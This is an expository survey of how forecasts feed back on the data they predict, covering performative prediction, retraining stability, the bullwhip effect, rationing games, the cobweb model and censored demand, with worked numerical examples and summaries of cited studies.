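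The method works only if nothing else changes. Suppose a product's sales grow by 10 units a month regardless of the forecast, and the firm forecasts that each month's sales will equal the previous month's. The forecast also rises by 10 each month, so the formula gives b = 1, the same result as for a forecast that fulfils itself. Hardt shows that if s and b can vary over time, successive changes no longer identify b unless one knows something about how s and b vary. Sampling noise also makes the estimate of b less reliable, especially near the fixed point, where the changes are small.

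Retraining itself works better in a changing world. As long as b/(1 + δ) stays within fixed limits strictly between −1 and 1, two firms that start with different forecasts end up making the same ones, even if the signal keeps changing. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data that shift partly in response to the model and partly for outside reasons. They redefine the stable and optimal models as ones that change over time, and work out when retraining can track them.

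Hardt applies the same arithmetic to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. If each new training set is 20 percent fresh human text and 80 percent text from the latest model, the distance between the model and the human text shrinks by a fifth per round, to about a tenth of its original size after ten rounds. If developers keep all the old text and add the same mixture each round, the distance shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of rounds, so reaching a tenth takes on the order of 100,000 rounds. These figures assume unlimited data in every round, so they exclude sampling errors, which could make rare expressions vanish.

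### Past the threshold

Stable models are hard to find when feedback is strong and the response has no simple formula. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They also show that any method that learns about the data only by retraining may need exponentially many retrainings. This second result doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

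The hard cases include squared error with an outcome that responds linearly, much as in Hardt's model, but with many parameters that must stay within fixed limits. Without the limits, the stable model could be found by solving a set of linear equations. The result also doesn't apply to a firm that forecasts a single number and whose outcome responds without jumps. That firm can forecast the middle of the range, see whether the outcome is higher or lower than the forecast, and keep halving the range. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against raising the penalty until retraining converges, because this can remove the equilibria that mattered.

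Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the firm choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over a long run is not noticeably higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a firm picks at random from all the models that such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable on average, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data that resulted from using the mixture. The theorem holds however the data respond, as long as the loss is bounded.

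In the example with the jump, a forecaster who retrains only on the latest round alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have been wrong by only 1/2 each time, so this forecaster has high regret. A forecaster who starts at 1 but retrains on all past rounds forecasts the average of past outcomes, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, .... These forecasts converge to 1/2, which is also the performative optimum here.

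Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning methods naturally prevent runaway feedback. That is fair for long-run averages, but the guarantee doesn't cover the latest model on its own, and individual forecasts may still swing. Rival models are also evaluated on data that the deployed models produced, so a coat shop that always stocks 60 coats and sells 60 has zero regret, even if it would have sold more by stocking more.

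### Several forecasters at once

When many firms forecast the same thing, each may have little influence on the data even if their combined influence is large. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the convergence theorem to n firms whose models jointly determine everyone's data. In the usual case, a firm's loss depends on the other firms only through the data. The condition then uses the product of each firm's β/γ and the sensitivity of its data to the whole set of models. If the squares of these n products add up to less than 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and the firms converge to it when they all retrain simultaneously.

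In one hypothetical example, five firms forecast the same outcome, each minimizing squared error, and the outcome falls by 0.3 for every unit that any one of them adds to its forecast. A single firm retraining would settle quickly. For five firms, the condition of Narang and colleagues reduces to a total influence below 1, but the total here is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If all five start 10 units above the stable forecast, they will be 15 below it after one retraining and 22.5 above it after two.

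In a stable equilibrium, each firm takes its data as given. Narang and colleagues also consider firms that account for how their own model changes the data, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium efficiently requires stricter conditions on the game.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies firms that adjust their models gradually, such as hedge funds that all predict the same price. Each firm's prediction is a weighted sum of the same features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The outcome is a fixed weighted sum of the features plus noise, minus the sum of the firms' predictions, each multiplied by that firm's influence, so the feedback is self-defeating. In every round, a firm multiplies each weight by exp(−η × the slope of its loss with respect to that weight), where the learning rate η controls the size of the adjustment,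 and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

They prove that, for given influences and under some technical conditions, all firms converge to the stable point if their learning rates are low enough. In this model the stable point is also optimal, meaning that it minimises the firms' total loss. They also prove that, for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic when the firms' collective influence (the sum of their individual influences) is high enough. Chaotic here means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Since each new firm adds to the collective influence, enough firms will produce chaos however low their fixed learning rates are.

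Their simulation has two independent features with variances 3 and 7. If p is the weight on the first feature and C the collective influence, one round changes p to

p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(20η(1 + C)(p − 0.7))).

The stable point is 0.7. With C = 14 and η = 0.05, a start at 0.2 leads to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and the weights never settle. With η = 0.01, the same start leads to 0.53, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.69. Near the stable point, each round multiplies the distance from 0.7 by 1 − 4.2η(1 + C), so at η = 0.05 the stable point stops attracting nearby forecasts once C passes about 8.5. Piliouras and Yu find that the chaos persists when firms estimate the slopes from noisy samples.

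The proof of chaos covers only two features and assumes that firms start from identical models and share one learning rate, so it is weaker evidence about markets where firms differ. An influence of 14 is also very large, because it means the outcome moves 14 units in the opposite direction for every unit by which all the forecasts change together. Still, the threshold is hard for firms to use in practice. Each firm can choose its own learning rate, but the safe rate depends on the influence of all the other firms, which it may not know.

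Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to any number of firms, with no limit on the firms' influence. This is consistent with the chaos result, because a firm loses its no-regret guarantee if it keeps a fixed learning rate while the firms' collective influence grows.

### When the data have a memory

Except where conditions drift over time, the convergence results above assume that the data respond immediately to the deployed model and don't depend on earlier models. This assumption fails when customers take weeks to notice a change, or buy less this month because they stocked up last month.

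*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the current distribution and the model. Here ε limits the effect of each. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the model is the best fit for the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use. Retraining converges to a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is less than 1. For squared error this means ε < 1/2, half the limit in the theorem without memory.

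Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter limit is necessary. Each outcome is 1 + ε × the last outcome + ε × the forecast, and the firm uses the last outcome as its forecast. With ε = 0.6 and a first outcome of 1, the next three are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and outcomes keep growing without bound. If the outcome were just 1 + 0.6 × the forecast, it would settle at 2.5.

If the firm raises its forecast by one unit and holds it there, the next outcome rises by 0.6. That outcome raises the one after it, and the total effect builds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5. The long-run feedback coefficient is therefore above 1, although the immediate coefficient of 0.6 looks safe. Estimating b from two retrainings would give 1.2, which matches neither figure.

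Memory can also dampen the swings. In another of their examples, the new distribution is a mixture of the old one and the one an immediate response would produce. If the two parts are equal, the firm with b = −1.2 from the table goes from 120 to 98 and then to 100.2, as it did with exponential smoothing, but here the smoothing comes from the customers' slow response.

Brown and colleagues prove that waiting for the data to settle before each retraining works under suitable conditions, but that retraining every round converges faster. Waiting would be a mistake for the firm with b = −1.2, because once its customers had responded fully, each retraining would again overshoot by a factor of 1.2.

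They also simulated a lender whose applicants fall into three groups, one reacting to the current credit-scoring model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. The applicants were copies of 18,357 people from a public credit data set, who adjusted their features to look more creditworthy. Retraining every round converged faster in every setting they tried, but waiting three rounds before retraining took fewer retrainings when the applicants' response was weak or moderate. Over the first ten rounds at the moderate setting, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest if the lender retrained every round, and 2.09 percent more if it waited.

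With memory, the best model is less obvious, because a model's loss depends on what came before it. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss after the data have fully adjusted to it. This definition ignores the firm's losses during the adjustment, which could be large if customers take years to adjust. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state that the next action starts from. The standard approach to such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best. The survey argues that more specialised methods can do better here, because the firm sees a sample of the current data in every round as well as its own loss.

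## Where the supply chain feeds back on the forecaster

In both the bullwhip effect and performative prediction, a forecast changes somebody's data. No paper seems to have treated one as an instance of the other, but their definitions can be compared. If the coffee shop switches from a four-week average to a 20-week one, its orders change, but the distribution of its sales stays the same. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the shop's distribution map is constant and its sensitivity ε is zero, so this is a static prediction problem. The feedback coefficient b is also zero.

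The wholesaler's data depend on the shop's forecast. If the wholesaler changes its own forecasting method, it still receives the same orders, and the same is true of firms at every stage. In the chain that Long and colleagues model, the equations include no effect running back towards the customer. The classical bullwhip effect is therefore not performative prediction for any firm in the chain. Each firm's forecast influences the next firm's data, which is enough to cause amplification.

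### Amplification without a loop

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) offers a way to see how much depends on the missing return path. For a group of firms that all retrain at once, it builds a matrix whose entry in row i and column j limits how far firm i's retrained model can move when firm j's model moves by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which it multiplies disturbances per round in the long run, is below 1. For the five firms in the earlier example, each of which moved the outcome by 0.3, the radius is 1.5.

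Now take a supply chain of four firms, and suppose each firm's forecast moves by three units when the forecast of the firm below it moves by one. All the influence runs upstream, so the spectral radius is zero. If the shop's forecast is one unit too high for a single round, the wholesaler's is three too high in the next round, then the distributor's is nine too high and the factory's 27. A round later the error has left the chain. Retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but the error has grown 27-fold on its way through. (The condition of Narang and colleagues fails here, because it adds up the squares of the influences without regard to who influences whom.)

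If the factory's forecast also affects the shop's, the chain becomes a loop, and a strong bullwhip effect can make it unstable even when the return effect is weak. For example, an error might grow 27-fold between the shop and the factory, and each unit of error at the factory might shift the shop's forecast by 0.04 units. The error then returns to the shop multiplied by 27 × 0.04, or 1.08, so it grows by 8 percent on every trip around the loop. If the firms passed errors on without amplifying them, retraining would converge for any return effect below 1.

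A radius above 1 doesn't prove that a particular system will fail, because the matrix records the largest possible effects and ignores their signs. The matrix also ignores memory, but in a supply chain this week's stock depends on last week's orders. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that fit supply chains more closely, including a form of time-series forecasting that uses delayed responses to predict how the data will shift.

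The classical model has no return path because of what it assumes about supply. In the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed lead time and the purchase price never changes, so nothing that happens upstream reaches the shop. In practice, delivery times, rationing and prices can all carry effects back down. (Empty shelves can also close a loop inside a single shop, by hiding demand from its records.)

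### Longer queues and larger orders

*Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) explains how delivery times depend on orders. While a supplier has spare capacity, more orders mean more deliveries. Once it reaches full capacity, further orders join the queue and everyone waits longer. Buyers respond by ordering further ahead. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate To Great Bubbles?* (Gonçalves, 2002) gives the example of retailers who keep two weeks' expected sales on order because delivery takes two weeks. If delivery starts to take four weeks, they double the amount on order, and the queue gets longer again.

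Spare capacity partly determines whether such a loop dies out. Suppose several coffee shops together sell 100 bags a week and have 200 on order from a wholesaler that needs at least two weeks to deliver. A breakdown raises the delay to three weeks, so the shops increase the amount on order to 300. If the wholesaler can ship only 100 bags a week, 300 bags take three weeks, so the shops' forecast of a three-week delay keeps coming true long after the breakdown is over. Gonçalves similarly finds that a temporary shortage can cause permanently long queues at a supplier with fixed capacity. If the wholesaler can ship 125 bags a week, 300 bags take 2.4 weeks, the shops cut the amount on order to 240, and the delay returns to two weeks. Here b is weekly sales divided by weekly capacity, which is 1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

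Longer delays also make shops want more safety stock. Suppose they put two more weeks' sales on order for every extra week of delay, one to cover the wait and one for safety. Until the extra safety stock arrives, b is 1.6 even with a capacity of 125. A delay of 2.5 weeks still shrinks to 2.4, then 2.24, then two weeks. A delay of three weeks grows to 3.2, 3.5 and 4.0. The dividing line is at about 2.7 weeks, so a slightly larger disturbance can turn into a bubble instead of dying out.

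The wholesaler can reverse the growth by raising its capacity above 133 bags a week when the delay is three weeks, or above 150 when it is four. Gonçalves also reports that a supplier that expands faster needs less new capacity. Once deliveries speed up, the loop runs in reverse, and orders collapse as shops reduce what they have on order. His model treats all retailers as one and includes only the habit of ordering further ahead, so it shows that this habit alone can produce a bubble, but not how often it does.

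A shop that has to forecast its lead time will also order more erratically, even if its orders don't affect delivery. Michna and Nielsen (2013), in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, find that estimating lead times with a moving average adds two terms to the bullwhip ratio. The target depends on the product of the demand forecast and the lead-time forecast. When the coffee shop raised its demand forecast by five bags a week, its target went up by ten bags. Raising its lead-time forecast from 2 to 2.5 weeks instead would have increased the target by 50 bags.

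Irregular orders can lengthen a queue even if they are no larger on average. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (2017) describes earlier models in which a supplier processes orders one at a time, and buyers who smooth their orders get shorter lead times. Shorter lead times partly offset the drawback of steady orders because they let a shop hold less safety stock.

### Ordering more than one needs

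In the rationing game of Lee and colleagues, identical retailers place orders before they know how much the manufacturer will produce. If total orders exceed output, the manufacturer divides its output among the retailers in proportion to their orders. Lee and colleagues prove that in equilibrium each retailer orders at least as much as it would if supply were unlimited, and orders more under mild conditions.

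Suppose two coffee shops each need exactly 100 bags. A shop loses $5 for every bag it is short and $1 for every bag left over. The wholesaler is equally likely to have enough bags to fill both orders or only 120, which it divides in proportion to the orders. If both shops order 100, each gets 60 in a shortage. If one orders 150 instead, it gets 72. The 12 extra bags save it $60 in a shortage, and the 50 unwanted bags cost it $50 when there is no shortage. Exaggerating its order therefore saves the shop $5 on average, and the other shop can make the same calculation.

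In equilibrium both shops order 150 bags. If there is a shortage, each gets 60, the same as if both had ordered the 100 they need. If there is no shortage, each has 50 too many. Either way, the wholesaler sees orders for 300 bags from shops that need 200. The size of the orders depends on how likely the shops think a shortage is. If they put the chance at 40 percent or less, neither exaggerates, and at 60 percent both order 225.

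If the wholesaler has 250 bags in good times rather than an unlimited supply, it still has more than the shops need, but it has to ration when their orders exceed 250. Exaggerating then costs a shop less, because the wholesaler no longer delivers every bag it orders. Each shop now does best by ordering five times as much as the other, and since they can't both do so, there is no equilibrium. *An equilibrium analysis of linear proportional and uniform allocation* finds that this can happen whenever a supplier rations in proportion to orders, and that a retailer can then justify any order above its needs, however large. Under uniform allocation, which offers every retailer an equal share and passes on to the others whatever some don't want, retailers order what they need. In the example, each shop would get 60 bags in a shortage however many it ordered.

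Lee and colleagues recommend another rule, allocating scarce goods by past sales, which General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard have used. This removes the reward for phantom orders, but it creates a different feedback loop, because a dealer that receives fewer cars sells fewer and may receive fewer the next time.

A supplier that forecasts from orders will mistake phantom orders for demand. Lee and colleagues describe how Hewlett-Packard rationed LaserJet III printers when it couldn't make enough of them. Orders surged, and managers couldn't tell how much of the surge was real demand. When the rationing stopped, many resellers cancelled their orders, and the surplus stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars. The resellers' fear of a shortage was self-fulfilling because their orders made printers scarcer, while a forecast of high orders at Hewlett-Packard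 was self-defeating because the capacity it justified ended the shortage that had driven up orders.

Good field evidence came only in 2019, when Bray, Yao and colleagues published *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, a study of 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain and the warehouse that supplied them. The warehouse filled only 36 percent of orders for a product when its stock of that product was in its lowest tenth, compared with 95 percent at other times. During these shortages, the chance that a store ordered the product on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 percent. Bray and colleagues estimate that this extra ordering added between 6 and 19 percent to their measures of the bullwhip effect.

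The stores were hoarding, however, not placing phantom orders. The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, so a store that exaggerated would have received goods it didn't want. The study is strong evidence that expected shortages bring orders forward, but it doesn't test the exaggeration that Lee and colleagues describe. Expected shortages may have a larger effect in industries with slower deliveries, since nearly all shipments in this chain arrived the next day.

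The store employees who placed the orders could see the warehouse's stock on their screens. This complicates the advice of Lee and colleagues that suppliers should share information about capacity and inventory. They expect sharing to prevent panics over imaginary shortages, but concede that it won't end the competition for goods in a real one. The supermarket data suggest that in a real shortage, buyers use the information to decide when to start hoarding.

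Some hoarding is not a calculated response to rationing. Sterman quotes a newspaper report from New Jersey after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 about a driver who waited in a half-mile queue for petrol with his tank three-quarters full. Purchase limits should shorten the queue if drivers like him are calculating, but may lengthen it if they are frightened, by confirming that petrol is scarce. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, report that buyers at the online retailer Alibaba panicked during Covid lockdowns, while an ordering algorithm that had learned how suppliers respond to orders reduced the swings that such panic causes. Most of the researchers worked for Alibaba, so this is the company's assessment of its own system.

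### Prices and the cobweb model

Forecasts that determine prices are usually self-defeating. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) gives the example of a company that predicts high demand, raises its price and thereby reduces demand. Producers who can't set the price face a similar loop through the quantity they produce. In the cobweb model, growers decide how much to plant from the price they expect at harvest. If they expect a high price, they plant more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down. Suppose

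price = 100 − d × forecast.

The number d is large if growers respond strongly to the expected price, or if buyers will take a larger harvest only at a much lower price. The feedback coefficient b is −d, and the only forecast that comes true is 100/(1 + d). The table shows what growers forecast each year. In the first two columns they expect last year's price, and in the third they move their forecast halfway towards it.

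| Year | d = 0.8, last price | d = 1.2, last price | d = 1.2, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 58.4 | 52 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 37.6 | 45.45 |
| 4 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 45.45 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 45.45 |
| Settles at | 55.6 | never | 45.45 |

In a real market, the swings in the second column would eventually stop growing, if only because growers have limited land. Sterman lists cycles in hog farming and crop production among the typical results of managing a stock with a long delay between ordering and delivery. For a hog farmer, the order is the decision to breed, and the delivery comes when the animals mature.

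Partial updating is the same rule as exponential smoothing. If the forecaster moves a fraction w of the way towards the latest outcome, each round multiplies the distance from the forecast that comes true by

1 − w × (1 − b).

With b = −1.2, this factor is −1.2 for full updating (w = 1) and −0.1 for halfway updating (w = 0.5). The forecast settles for any positive w below about 0.91. If b is above 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive w because 1 − b is negative. For the shops that add two weeks' sales to their orders for each week of delay, b is 1.6, so the factor is 1.6 with full updating, 1.3 with halfway updating, and 1.06 when w is 0.1.

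Moving the forecast only partway toward the outcome helps when the outcome falls on the other side of the forecast that would prove correct. For growers with d = 1.2, that forecast is 45.45. A forecast of 50 leads to a price of 40, so moving halfway brings the next forecast to 45. Shops that expect a delay of three weeks get 3.2 weeks, which is on the same side of their correct forecast, 2.67, but further away. A smaller step therefore only slows their forecast's move away from 2.67.

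A delay can still be useful if somebody acts during it. In Gonçalves's simulations, supply chains are more stable when retailers take longer to notice late deliveries, because the supplier has time to speed up production before the retailers overreact. With real-time information about delays, the system becomes highly unstable. Slow updating helps here only because new capacity eventually reduces b.

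### Forecasting the price that will come true

In 1961 the economist John Muth objected that growers in the cobweb model never learn from a mistake they make every year. After every high price they expect another and get a low one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could profit by planting more when the others planted less. Muth proposed that people's expectations match, on average, what the correct economic theory would predict, and he called such expectations rational. Growers who know the equation with d = 1.2 forecast 45.45, the price is 45.45, and the cycle never starts. Bad weather still moves the price in ways growers can't predict. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, some people hoped that this line of work would solve the problem of performativity altogether.

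Muth's solution requires a grower to know d and to be confident that the other growers know it too. If the others forecast 50, the price will be 40, and a grower who planned for 45.45 will be wrong despite understanding the market perfectly. Growers could estimate d from two successive changes in their forecasts, as a firm that retrains can estimate b, but a late frost in either year would distort the estimate. A machine-learning model may also be too simple to represent the correct forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the theory of performative prediction doesn't assume that perfect forecasts are possible, even when nobody reacts to them.

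Rational expectations also don't determine the outcome when more than one forecast would come true. If the shops add two weeks' sales for each week of delay and the wholesaler can ship 125 bags a week, a delay of either 2 or 2.67 weeks will come true if everyone expects it. If the shops only order ahead and the wholesaler can ship 100 bags a week, any delay of two weeks or more will come true if everyone expects it. Shops that understand the wholesaler's queue perfectly can still be stuck in a long one, because no single shop can shorten it by changing its own forecast.

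The channels differ in sign and speed, and in who can see enough of the data to notice the loop.

| Channel | Sign of the feedback | Delay | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop forecasts demand (classical model) | None for the shop | One ordering period before the wholesaler notices | The shop sees sales, the wholesaler only orders |
| Buyers forecast delivery times | Positive, and above 1 if buyers react strongly and capacity is tight | As long as the queue takes to grow | The supplier sees the whole queue, each buyer only its own deliveries |
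| Buyers forecast a shortage | Positive | Short, since buyers can order at once | Each buyer knows its own needs, the supplier sees only orders |
| Supplier forecasts demand from phantom orders | Negative | The time it takes to build capacity | The supplier sees orders and later cancellations |
| Firm sets its price from a demand forecast | Negative | Short, if customers respond quickly | The firm sees its own prices and sales |
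| Growers plan output from a price forecast | Negative | A growing season, or the time animals take to mature | Everyone sees the price, but growers don't see one another's plans |

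## Simulations of forecasters that learn from their own sales and orders

Censored demand can lower a forecast further with every retraining. Suppose weekly demand for a product is 80 or 120 units with equal chance. The shop first stocks 100 units each week, which is the true average demand. It sells 80 in weak weeks and 100 in strong ones, so over many weeks its sales average 90. It then forecasts 90 and stocks that amount, and its average sales fall to 85. With further retraining, the forecast keeps falling toward 80.

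| Forecast and stock | Average sales | Average error against recorded sales | Customers turned away per week, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 82.5 | 81.25 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 80 (limit) | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The stock approaches 80, where the forecast is right every week and the shop loses every sale above 80. A manager who judges the forecast by its error will think it improves with every retraining. An extra unit of stock brings an extra sale in half of all weeks, so the feedback coefficient b is 0.5 and retraining converges. The forecast it converges to is stable but not optimal. If a lost sale costs more than an unsold unit, the shop should stock 120.

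Safety stock helps only if it is large enough, because the shop calculates it from the same sales records. True demand has a standard deviation of 20, but recorded sales of 80 and 100 have a standard deviation of only 10. If the shop stocks its average sales plus z standard deviations of those sales, each retraining multiplies the gap between its stock and 80 by (1 + z)/2, as long as the shop still runs out in strong weeks. With z = 0.5, the stock falls from 100 to 95, then 91, and continues towards 80. With z = 1.5, it rises from 100 to 105, 111, 119 and 129, then settles at 130, where its sales records capture all demand.

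### Seats held back for full fares

Airlines have a harder version of this problem, because some passengers who would have paid full fare buy cheap tickets instead. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyse an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for full-fare passengers. In the spiral-down effect, full-fare sales fall as passengers switch to cheap tickets, so the airline holds back fewer seats on the next flight. It then sells more cheap tickets, and full-fare sales fall again.

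The airline holds back some seats for full-fare passengers and stops selling cheap tickets once only that many seats are left. This number is called the protection level. The airline in the model sets it by Littlewood's rule, a standard formula from 1972. It holds back seats until the chance of selling the last one at full fare equals the cheap fare divided by the full fare. If a cheap ticket costs 70 percent of the full fare, the right level is the number of seats that full-fare demand exceeds on 70 percent of flights.

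Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, work through an example of a flight with 100 seats and these fares. The airline believes that about 75 bargain hunters book first and about 75 full-fare passengers book later, which gives a protection level of 70. In fact, about 50 bargain hunters book first, followed by about 50 flexible passengers, who will pay the full fare but take a cheap ticket if one is available, and then about 50 who buy only full-fare tickets. The best protection level is 95. In the simulation, the airline starts at 100 and adjusts the level after each flight based on its full-fare sales. In all ten runs, the level falls to zero, the worst possible value. The flight earns the equivalent of about 96 full fares on average with 95 seats held back, and about 71 with none held back.

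The level keeps falling because full-fare sales can exceed it only when some cheap seats go unsold, and on this flight the cheap seats nearly always sell out. So the airline almost never sees full-fare sales above the level, whatever it is, and concludes that it is holding back too many seats.

How far the level falls depends on what the airline records and on who books first. The table below assumes that the airline raises the level by three small steps after a flight on which the recorded number exceeds it, and lowers it by seven after any other flight. The level then stops drifting when the recorded number exceeds it on 70 percent of flights, as Littlewood's rule requires.

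| Passengers, in order of booking | What the airline records | Level settles near | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 bargain hunters, 75 full-fare | Every full-fare request | 70 | 70 |
| 75 bargain hunters, 75 full-fare | Full-fare sales | 20 | 70 |
| 50 bargain hunters, 50 flexible, 50 full-fare | Full-fare sales | 0 | 95 |
| 50 bargain hunters, 50 flexible, 50 full-fare | Every full-fare request | 95 | 95 |
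| 50 flexible, 50 bargain hunters, 50 full-fare | Every full-fare request | Just under 50 | 100 |

If no passenger is flexible and the airline counts every full-fare request, its data don't depend on the level, and the level stays where it should be. If the airline counts only sales, the level drops to about 20 even without flexible passengers. It stops there because bargain hunters no longer fill the remaining seats, and full-fare passengers buy some of those left. Counting every request solves the problem when flexible passengers book after the cheap tickets have gone. When they book first, they buy cheap tickets and the airline mistakes them for bargain hunters, so the level ends up far too low even if the airline counts every request.

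### Correcting for empty shelves

A shop can at least record the days it sold out. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulate a year of daily deliveries to test how much that helps. Each day the shop forecasts the next day's demand and stocks enough to meet it with a chosen probability. It sees only its sales and bases its next forecast on them.

The simulations compare three versions of exponential smoothing. The standard version treats sales as demand. The second treats sales on a sold-out day as the minimum demand could have been and estimates how much higher it probably was. The third applies the same correction to hourly sales, so it also uses the hour when the shelf emptied.

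| Target for days without a stockout | Method | Achieved | Lost sales | Unsold units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Standard | 50.9% | 3,522 | 1,596 |
| 80% | Corrected, daily | 75.1% | 639 | 2,914 |
| 80% | Corrected, hourly | 72.8% | 393 | 2,322 |
| 95% | Standard | 87.7% | 229 | 4,678 |
| 95% | Corrected, daily | 93.1% | 126 | 5,191 |
| 95% | Corrected, hourly | 93.0% | 94 | 4,094 |

A target of 80 percent suits a shop that loses four times as much from a missed sale as from an unsold unit. At those costs, the daily correction saves 65 percent of the total and the hourly correction saves 75 percent. At a target of 95 percent, which suits a shop that loses 19 times as much from a missed sale, the savings are only 16 and 35 percent, because the shop rarely sells out and has less to correct.

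The savings at 80 percent are probably an upper limit, since Pedregal and Trapero concede that no inventory manager would keep following the standard forecast as it fell without stepping in. Their demand data are also artificial, and they call for tests on company data.

If a shop stocks 80 every week, its sales records look the same whether strong weeks bring 120 customers or 500, so no correction to those records can show how high demand goes. The shop has to stock more for a while to find out. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculate how much a few such weeks help. Their shop has sales figures from many weeks at one limited stock level and from a few weeks with enough stock for the highest possible demand. They judge each method by its worst-case regret, which is the largest extra cost it could incur, compared with the best stock level, under any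 pattern of demand.

If the shop treats sales as demand, more data can make its decisions worse. Suppose it wants to meet demand in 80 percent of weeks and has 100 weekly sales figures, 95 from weeks when it stocked 70 units and five from weeks when it was fully stocked. It orders the 80th-smallest figure, which cannot be above 70 however much it sold in the five fully stocked weeks. If it had used only those five figures, it would have ordered the fourth-smallest, which could be well above 70.

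The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator from survival analysis. Suppose a shop sold 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 units in five weeks, and turned customers away in the weeks when it sold 30 and 70. Each week starts with a weight of 1/5. The estimator splits the weight of the 30-unit week equally among the three weeks with higher sales, then moves all the weight of the 70-unit week to the 90-unit week. The final weights are 1/5 on 10, 4/15 on 50 and 8/15 on 90. A shop that wants to meet demand in half of all weeks would order 90 units. If it had treated sales as demand, it would have ordered 50.

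With 50 weeks of data, all from limited stock, this method has a worst-case regret of 0.043, on a scale where the highest possible demand is 1 and the costs of one missing and one unsold unit add up to 1. The regret falls to 0.033 if one of the 50 weeks had full stock, and to 0.017 if five did. After a few dozen weeks at limited stock, more of them don't help. Kumar and Mouchtaki's own method cuts the regret with five full-stock weeks by another 40 percent. These figures are guarantees against the least favourable demand, so an ordinary shop may gain less. But the shop stuck at 80 would gain a lot, because stocking 120 for five weeks would give it a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one strong week.

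Tests on real sales have found smaller effects. Van der Haar, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand*, use M5, a public set of Walmart's daily sales from 2011 to 2016. M5 contains no stock records, so they invent past stock levels that would have run out on 20 or 40 percent of days. In 12 settings, they compare a neural network that corrects for these stockouts with one that treats sales as demand. The uncorrected network's decisions cost between 0.6 and 5.6 percent more in ten settings, while the corrected network's decisions cost 1.4 and 4.8 percent more in the other two. The type of model mattered more than the correction, since linear models with the correction cost about 6 to 17 percent more than the best network.

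One likely reason for the small effect is that van der Haar and colleagues' networks never retrain on the results of their decisions. In the example with demand of 80 or 120, a single forecast from sales capped by stock is 10 units too low, and repeated retraining doubles the error to 20. A test on a fixed history measures only the error in the first forecast. The test also treats Walmart's recorded sales as true demand, although some of its shelves may have been empty too.

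### Learned forecasts along a chain

A retailer's forecasts also affect the orders from which its supplier learns. *Model retraining and information sharing in a supply chain* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2021) examines how retraining alone affects a supply chain of five firms. Each firm's model consists of the average and standard deviation of the orders it has received. The firm stocks the average plus 1.96 standard deviations, and deliveries arrive before the next period. Average customer demand jumps to a new level every 50 to 100 periods, so the firms need to retrain from time to time.

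As long as no firm retrains its model, each firm orders what it has shipped, and order swings don't grow. A firm that retrains changes its stock target and places one unusually large or small order. Its supplier takes that order as a sign that demand has become more variable, raises its safety stock and places an even more unusual order. In one version of the simulation, each firm checks every period whether recent orders still fit its model, and retrains if they don't. Even when the model is correct, the check triggers retraining 5 percent of the time. When the firms used short stretches of data, they retrained needlessly often, and the stocks of the firms furthest upstream became extremely high.

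In another version, only the retailer retrained, and the other four firms copied its model. All five then held the same stock, and the chain lost far fewer sales. However, firms that decided for themselves when to retrain did better than firms that never retrained, provided they used enough data, so the improvement does not show that retraining less is better.

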